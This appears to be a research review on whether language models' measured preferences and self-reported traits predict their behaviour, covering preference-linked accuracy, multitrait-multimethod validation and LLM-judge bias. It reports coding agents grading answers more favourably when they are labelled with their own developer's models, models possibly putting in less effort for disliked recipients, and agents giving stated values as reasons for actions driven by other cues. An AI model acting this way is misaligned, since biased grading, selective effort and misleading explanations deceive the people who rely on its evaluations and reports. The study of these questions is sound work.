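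The models' accuracy hardly depended on their preferences. They answered yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading test, after the user explained that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive rank correlation, 0.64, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients, a difference too small for most users to notice.

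Betley and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked models to pick at random between leisure activities, a task in which preferences should have had no influence. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, the correlation between how much the model said it liked an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.81. The correlation was 0.52 when the model had access to a clock, which it could have used to make a random choice. It fell to 0.07 with a coin-flipping tool, which left the model no freedom over how to choose.

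The models might have picked activities to protect the user, for example from risk, rather than because they liked them. To test this, Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. For Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, liking still predicted the picks after controlling for welfare (a partial correlation of 0.44), while welfare added almost nothing (0.08). For Opus 4.8, welfare was the stronger predictor (0.35, against 0.14 for liking). The two ratings are closely related, so the experiment can't fully separate a model's preference from its concern for the user.

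### Behaviour in environments with tools

Slama and colleagues extended their test to tasks that require several steps and tools such as web search and a command line. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. Success would benefit either one of the model's five most preferred recipients or one of its five least preferred. They found no significant difference between the two groups for any model.

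This null result is weak evidence against a small effect. With five attempts per task and recipient, each model made 1,325 attempts on GAIA for its preferred recipients and as many for the others. If attempts were independent and half succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would be indistinguishable from noise, though a difference of ten points probably would not.

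There was also no check that the scores could go up. Before settling on writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman strongly urged models to try hard on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but the scores didn't improve. If models already do their best on such tests, a preferred outcome can't raise their scores, although a disliked one could still lower them.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort instead of accuracy and found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Measuring effort can reveal a difference that the final success rate doesn't show. For example, a model might complete every transfer that works the first time but give up sooner on the difficult ones when it dislikes the recipient.

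In a larger experiment by the same team, coding agents graded answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers inferred the agents' loyalty to their developers from the grades rather than measuring it beforehand, so the experiment is strong evidence of biased behaviour but not a full test of whether measured preferences predict behaviour.

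*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a stricter test, using preferences fitted only to answers outside a game to predict outcomes within it. The comparison covers the final round, when players have no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain an error. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

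Researchers who study agents also need to separate what a model does from how it explains its actions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate websites, with values written into their instructions. Agents with the same value acted more alike than agents with different ones. But some cited their value and then followed a generic cue, for example by giving universalism as the reason for clicking on discounts. Because the values were assigned, the study tests instruction-following more than the models' own preferences, but an agent could rationalise its own preferences in the same way.

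### What a null result can rule out

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences from pairwise choices do not act as incentives, and Ackerman adds in his post that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore "likely not a safety concern". The writing experiment supports the first claim for seven models and four tasks, but not the second, because a preference could affect behaviour without affecting the quality of a text. A surgeon who likes some patients more than others might operate equally well on all of them but still let her preferences influence whom she recommends for a scarce treatment.

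Slama and colleagues found that the same preferences, in the same five models, predicted advice and refusals well but accuracy poorly, so weak preferences can't explain the poor prediction of accuracy. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on performance, or that the preferences are only learned associations. If training suppresses the effect, it might reappear in ambiguous situations where helpfulness gives no clear direction. If the preferences are only learned associations, they might never affect much beyond answers to similar questions.

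Predicting what a model does also requires assumptions about what it believes. A model that doesn't believe an essay can save pandas has no reason to write a better one for them. One reader of Ackerman's post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes in the same competition did change their writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a reasonable reply, but a model may avoid helping with bioweapons even in a story it doesn't believe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a simple grid world to separately estimate an agent's beliefs, its preferences and the process that turns both into an action. It reports a gap between belief and action, so an agent can fail to act on a preference even when it has the relevant information.

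Making a scenario more convincing can also reveal the purpose of the test. If a prompt dwells on how much the pandas need the money, the model may work out that the researcher wants to see more effort. Any improvement would then show that the model can guess the test's purpose, and the behavioural task would have become another self-report. The same problem can arise when the model can still see its answers to the preference measure. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu give models questionnaires on privacy and helping others, then ask about sharing data in the same session, with the earlier answers still visible. A model may match its later choices to those answers because it can see them. Wang and Koch's planted positions showed how strongly some models defend what appears to be their own earlier view.

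Slama and colleagues avoided this by measuring preferences and behaviour in separate conversations. Adding a plea for effort to their performance tasks would show whether the scores could have risen. Asking Zhou and Ackerman's models for donation advice about the same outcomes would show whether utilities that did not improve an essay still influence what the models recommend.

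## Do the different methods agree about the same model?

When a measured preference fails to predict behaviour, the preference score may be wrong, the behavioural task may be flawed, or the two may not reflect the same value. We can't tell which from a single correlation. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several attributes by several methods and examining all the correlations together in a matrix. Psychologists still use this matrix, and Marsh and colleagues have extended it with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly attributes would correlate if the measurements contained no error.

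### Reading the matrix

Suppose researchers score a group of models on honesty and freedom, once with a questionnaire and once by coding free text. The numbers below are invented. Each is a correlation across the models, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Honesty, questionnaire | Freedom, questionnaire | Honesty, free text | Freedom, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
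| Freedom, questionnaire | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Honesty, free text | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Freedom, free text | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.78) |

The correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 compare the same value across two methods, and they have to be high to show convergent validity. The correlations of 0.15 and 0.12 compare different values across different methods, so they should be the lowest in the table. The correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 compare different values within one method. They should also be lower than 0.60 and 0.55, or the scores would reflect the method more than the value. Campbell and Fiske add that the values should relate to one another in the same way under every method, which researchers can check properly only with three or more values.

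Now suppose the researchers replace the free text with a second questionnaire. The two honesty scores correlate at 0.70, which looks like an improvement. But honesty on the first questionnaire also correlates at 0.65 with freedom on the second. A simple model shows what may have happened:

score = t × value + m × answering habit + error

The answering habit, which could be a tendency to agree with any statement, affects both questionnaires. If all the parts are standardised and unrelated, two scores for the same value correlate at t² + m², where t is the effect of the value on each score and m is the effect of the habit. Scores for different values correlate at m². Here t² is 0.05 and m² is 0.65, so almost all of the 0.70 correlation between scores for the same value comes from the answering habit, and publishing that figure alone would be misleading.

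The correlation of 0.65 could also arise because honesty and freedom do go together in these models. Only a method that isn't affected by the habit can show which explanation is right. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two questionnaires with the same answer scale is close to the reliability end.

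Low agreement between methods is also common in research on people. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, but at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of courtesy. They found similar problems in many other studies.

### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras measured five behavioural tendencies in 25 models using self-report, human ratings, LLM judges and simple counts of text features. The tendencies are conversational habits, such as caution and long-windedness, rather than values, and a model can be long-winded whatever its priorities are. But the study tests self-report under fairly favourable conditions because its items describe things that chatbots do, whereas earlier failures of the Big Five could have meant only that human personality traits don't suit models.

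He wrote 240 statements for models to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four possible replies. Models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Using the first 15 runs, he looked for statements whose ratings rose and fall together across models, and kept 100 that formed five groups:

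- responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (refusing or treating ambiguous requests with caution)
- boldness (giving original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help)

The other 15 runs gave nearly the same five factors, with a congruence of at least 0.957, where 1 means an identical pattern. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.930 for each factor. This replication used new answers from the same 25 models, so it doesn't show that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, at least 90 of the 100 items stayed with their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

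To measure behaviour, he gave every model 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each, 2,500 in all. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies, but none of them judged replies from its own developer's models. He also recruited 151 people to rate 300 of the replies, and they gave 906 ratings in total. The table shows how closely the methods agreed in how they ranked the models.

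| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well, so the models' replies differ in ways that both can detect. Self-report hardly tracked those differences. Its average correlation with human ratings had a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even moderate average agreement for these models and requests.

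Self-reports and human ratings of guardedness differed widely for some models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was slightly below average in its self-report but 1.92 standard deviations above average in human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.98 standard deviations below average in its self-report but slightly above average in human ratings. The correlation between the two measures rose to 0.35 on the four requests that Contreras had designed to bring out caution, but four requests are too few for a firm estimate.

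The gap between self-reports and behaviour also appears when behaviour is measured without raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies. The two self-report formats, statements and scenarios, also produced unrelated rankings of the models.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Random error makes two measures agree less than the attributes behind them do. Researchers can estimate the correlation without this error by dividing by the reliabilities of both measures:

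corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the halves. Reliability was 0.31 for verbosity. The self-report scores were so repeatable (0.99) that they need almost no correction. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by √0.31 corrects for the noise in the ratings and gives about 0.72, or 0.71 with Contreras's unrounded numbers. Even if models described their verbosity perfectly, ratings this noisy could not have correlated with self-report at more than about 0.56, so 0.40 is a fairly good result.

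The same correction makes little difference for guardedness. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so the correlation only changes from −0.14 to −0.18 (−0.14/√0.62). Noisy ratings therefore can't explain why self-report failed there.

The corrected correlation is also less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the original 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by √0.31 gives −0.32 to 1.26, and a correlation above 1 is impossible. This rough calculation also treats the reliability as exactly known, although it was estimated from 25 models. When Contreras analysed the 20 requests one at a time, the correlation for verbosity was positive for 13 of them, which is some further evidence of a link. The self-reports probably contain some information about verbosity, but the corrected figure of 0.72 is not reliable.

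The formula also can't remove a bias that two measures share. If the same style raises both self-report scores and judges' ratings, the observed correlation already includes the effect of that style, and the correction makes that effect larger.

### When judges agree with self-report

Responsiveness may be an example of such a shared bias. Models' ratings of their own responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings, but only 0.18 with ratings by people who read replies from the same models. The judges' ratings still had a correlation of 0.59 with those people's ratings.

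A single shared quality doesn't explain these three correlations well. Suppose self-report, judges and people all measure the same quality, with strengths a, b and c. The three correlations are then ab, bc and ac. The product of the first two is ac × b², which can't exceed ac because b is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and people, ac, should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the shortfall by itself, because the same noise would also have lowered the 0.59.

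However, the evidence is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, and the direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gives p = 0.042 with no correction for examining five factors. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras had formally rejected the idea that one quality accounts for all three correlations. He later found that he had not reversed the scores of items that count against each factor, and fixing this weakened the result.

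If the shared bias is real, it may come from training. Developers train models to sound like helpful assistants, and a model may use that standard both when it describes itself and when it judges another model's reply. Contreras checked whether longer replies, heavier formatting or more exclamation marks could explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings. The correlation was 0.67 after he controlled for all three, so those features don't explain it.

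A developer who compared the responsiveness scores only with LLM judges' ratings to save money would have found a correlation of 0.53 and probably kept the questionnaire. Adding more judges would not have exposed the problem, because judges with the same bias agree with one another. A model's self-description and another model's rating are not fully independent methods in the matrix.

People's ratings of each tendency make it possible to check the judges' ratings. Judges are a reasonable substitute for people on guardedness but a poor one on deference, where their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.25. The judges' verbosity ratings also followed word count more closely than people's did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.44 respectively.

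### There are very few models to compare

When researchers test whether two methods rank models in the same order, each model provides only one data point, however many times it answers. Contreras collected about 258,000 answers, but his correlations are based on 25 data points. By comparison, a psychologist can test a questionnaire on a thousand people.

The usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r from N independent models is to convert it to

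z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). For a correlation of 0.30 and 25 models, z is 0.31 and the standard error is 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.62. Two methods with an observed correlation of 0.30 might therefore be unrelated or might agree quite well. With 50 models the interval would be 0.02 to 0.53, and with 100 it would be 0.11 to 0.47. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

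Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. If each of the 17 developers in Contreras's sample counted as one independent case, the interval around 0.30 would run from −0.21 to 0.68.

Models from different developers are also alike. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one piece of advice from each of ten models from different families and measured the share that favoured whichever of two actions was more popular among the models. The average share never fell below 83%, even in scenarios that divided people evenly. It would be about 62% if each model chose at random. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from several countries had nearly identical value profiles when they chose between actions in scenarios, with correlations close to 1.

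This similarity between models makes agreement between methods harder to detect. Suppose the true differences between models on some value are half as large as the random error in their scores. The reliability of each score is then 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 0.20. Two methods that measured exactly the same value would correlate at only 0.20, and a study of 25 models could easily miss that correlation. A near-zero correlation across models may therefore mean that the models hardly differ on that value. Small differences can't be the whole explanation in Contreras's study, because people and judges agreed on many of the differences between models.

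### Comparing methods within one model

When there are too few models to compare, researchers can ask whether the methods agree across many situations, or about the order of a model's values. The comparisons of questionnaires with reply probabilities and of stated with revealed rankings took this approach. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) extends it to more methods, using the same 5,144 situations for 35 model configurations. The situations come from Value Portrait, AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas and MoralChoice.

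Each model rated every prepared response separately, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, wrote its own answer, and completed the PVQ-40 questionnaire. The methods can disagree. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The answer GLM-4.7 wrote itself focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

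Ratings usually predicted choices. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The effect was positive in all 17 and in every collection, and ten configurations passed all the study's statistical checks. This is good evidence that the two methods measure something in common, although both have the model judge the same prepared texts.

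The team also converted each model's ratings, choices and free answers into rankings of Schwartz's ten values. The ranking from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from choices but only 0.43 with the ranking from free answers. Choices and free answers correlated at 0.50. The questionnaire and free answers correlated at 0.04 in the 14 configurations where the team could calculate the correlation.

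A correlation of 0.73 could come largely from values that most models share. If nearly every model puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, any two methods that pick up this pattern will agree, even if neither detects what is distinctive about a model. To find out how much of the agreement is specific to a model, researchers could correlate one model's ratings with another model's choices. If that correlation were 0.70, the methods would have revealed very little about what distinguishes either model.

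Chetvergov and colleagues ran a similar check on situations, comparing the values in a model's free answer with the values in responses it had rated highly, either for the same situation or for a randomly chosen one. Similarity, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, was higher for the same situation in all 18 configurations they could test, but the median difference was only 0.07. Knowing which responses a model endorses in a situation therefore helps only slightly in predicting the values in its free answer.

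The program that scored the free answers may account for some of the weak agreement. ValueLlama, the team's main scorer, detected no value in 47% of the answers, while another program detected several values in 96%. The coverage was too low for the team to tell whether any configuration had the same value profile in its ratings and its free answers.

The models were most consistent when they chose between their own earlier answer and a prepared one. All 17 configurations that met the study's criteria preferred their own answer, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 means choosing it every time, in both orders of presentation. But a model might prefer its own answer because it is more detailed or more familiar in style, so this preference isn't clear evidence of a stable value.

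### Evidence from personality and advice

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 instruction-trained models answered personality questionnaires with how they behaved. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The behavioural tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and moral dilemmas in which the user disagrees with the model. The study measured honesty by checking whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

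They then asked whether traits predicted behaviour in the direction that research on people would suggest. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its associations went in the expected direction, and it was the only model clearly above chance.

Their analysis compared repeated runs of each model, under three system prompts and three sampling temperatures. A model's traits may vary too little between such runs to reveal a link with behaviour. A second experiment avoided this problem by instructing the models to be agreeable. Their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but they were barely more likely to give in to the user's opinion. Agreeable people tend to conform, but it is less clear that an agreeable chatbot should, so the missing effect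 could mean that the human pattern doesn't apply to chatbots.

Taubenfeld and colleagues matched self-report to behaviour more closely by basing each advice scenario on a specific questionnaire statement. They used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that an obviously right answer would not override a model's general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't strictly conflict, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive action. Comparing the models with each other gives stronger evidence that the methods disagree, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice.

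### Three readings of the disagreement

If several different methods agree and one does not, that one may be wrong. For guardedness, people and judges roughly agreed, but self-report differed. Agreement isn't proof, though, because methods can share a bias. Researchers could get better evidence by training one copy of a model to refuse doubtful requests more often, then giving every test to both the trained copy and the original. If the trained copy refuses twice as often with real users but its guardedness questionnaire score stays the same, the questionnaire is not measuring guardedness correctly.

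Alternatively, each method may measure something real but different. How a model describes itself, which of two replies it picks and what it writes for a user could each be stable and have separate causes. If so, each method should predict new results of its own kind better than the other methods do. Some findings fit this pattern. The pairwise preferences that Slama and colleagues measured predicted donation advice very well but barely affected accuracy, and ratings predicted choices in Chetvergov and colleagues' situations better than they predicted free answers. People may be similar, since *Knowing But Not Doing* reports only a weak match between self-reported and enacted values in both people and models. Researchers who accept this reading can keep all the methods, but they should name what each score measures, such as "endorsement of honest replies", instead of calling every score "honesty".

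A model may also have no general values to measure. It might put candour first when it reviews code and kindness first when it talks to someone in mourning, so an overall honesty score would describe neither case. To check this, researchers need to test the same situations with every method. If the methods agree about each situation but the model's priorities change between situations, its values depend on the situation. If its priorities stay the same across situations within each method but differ between methods, the methods are measuring different things. If the scores change when researchers repeat the same method on the same situation, they are too noisy to support any conclusion.

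Existing results are mixed on whether values are local. Hung found that only about an eighth of the variance between models held across question formats, which counts against a general preference. But if values were local and the methods sound, a model's free answers should closely match its ratings of the same situations, and Chetvergov and colleagues found only a slight match. The answer may also differ by attribute, since verbosity shows signs of a general tendency that self-report partly captures, while deference shows almost no sign of one.

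A study could decide between these readings by combining the shared situations of Chetvergov and colleagues with the human ratings of Contreras, and applying them to values themselves. The human ratings need not be expensive, since Contreras paid his raters $2.50 a session, or about $400 in total. Four times as many ratings of similar quality would raise the reliability of the verbosity scores from 0.31 to about 0.64. Finding 50 or 100 independently trained models would be much harder.
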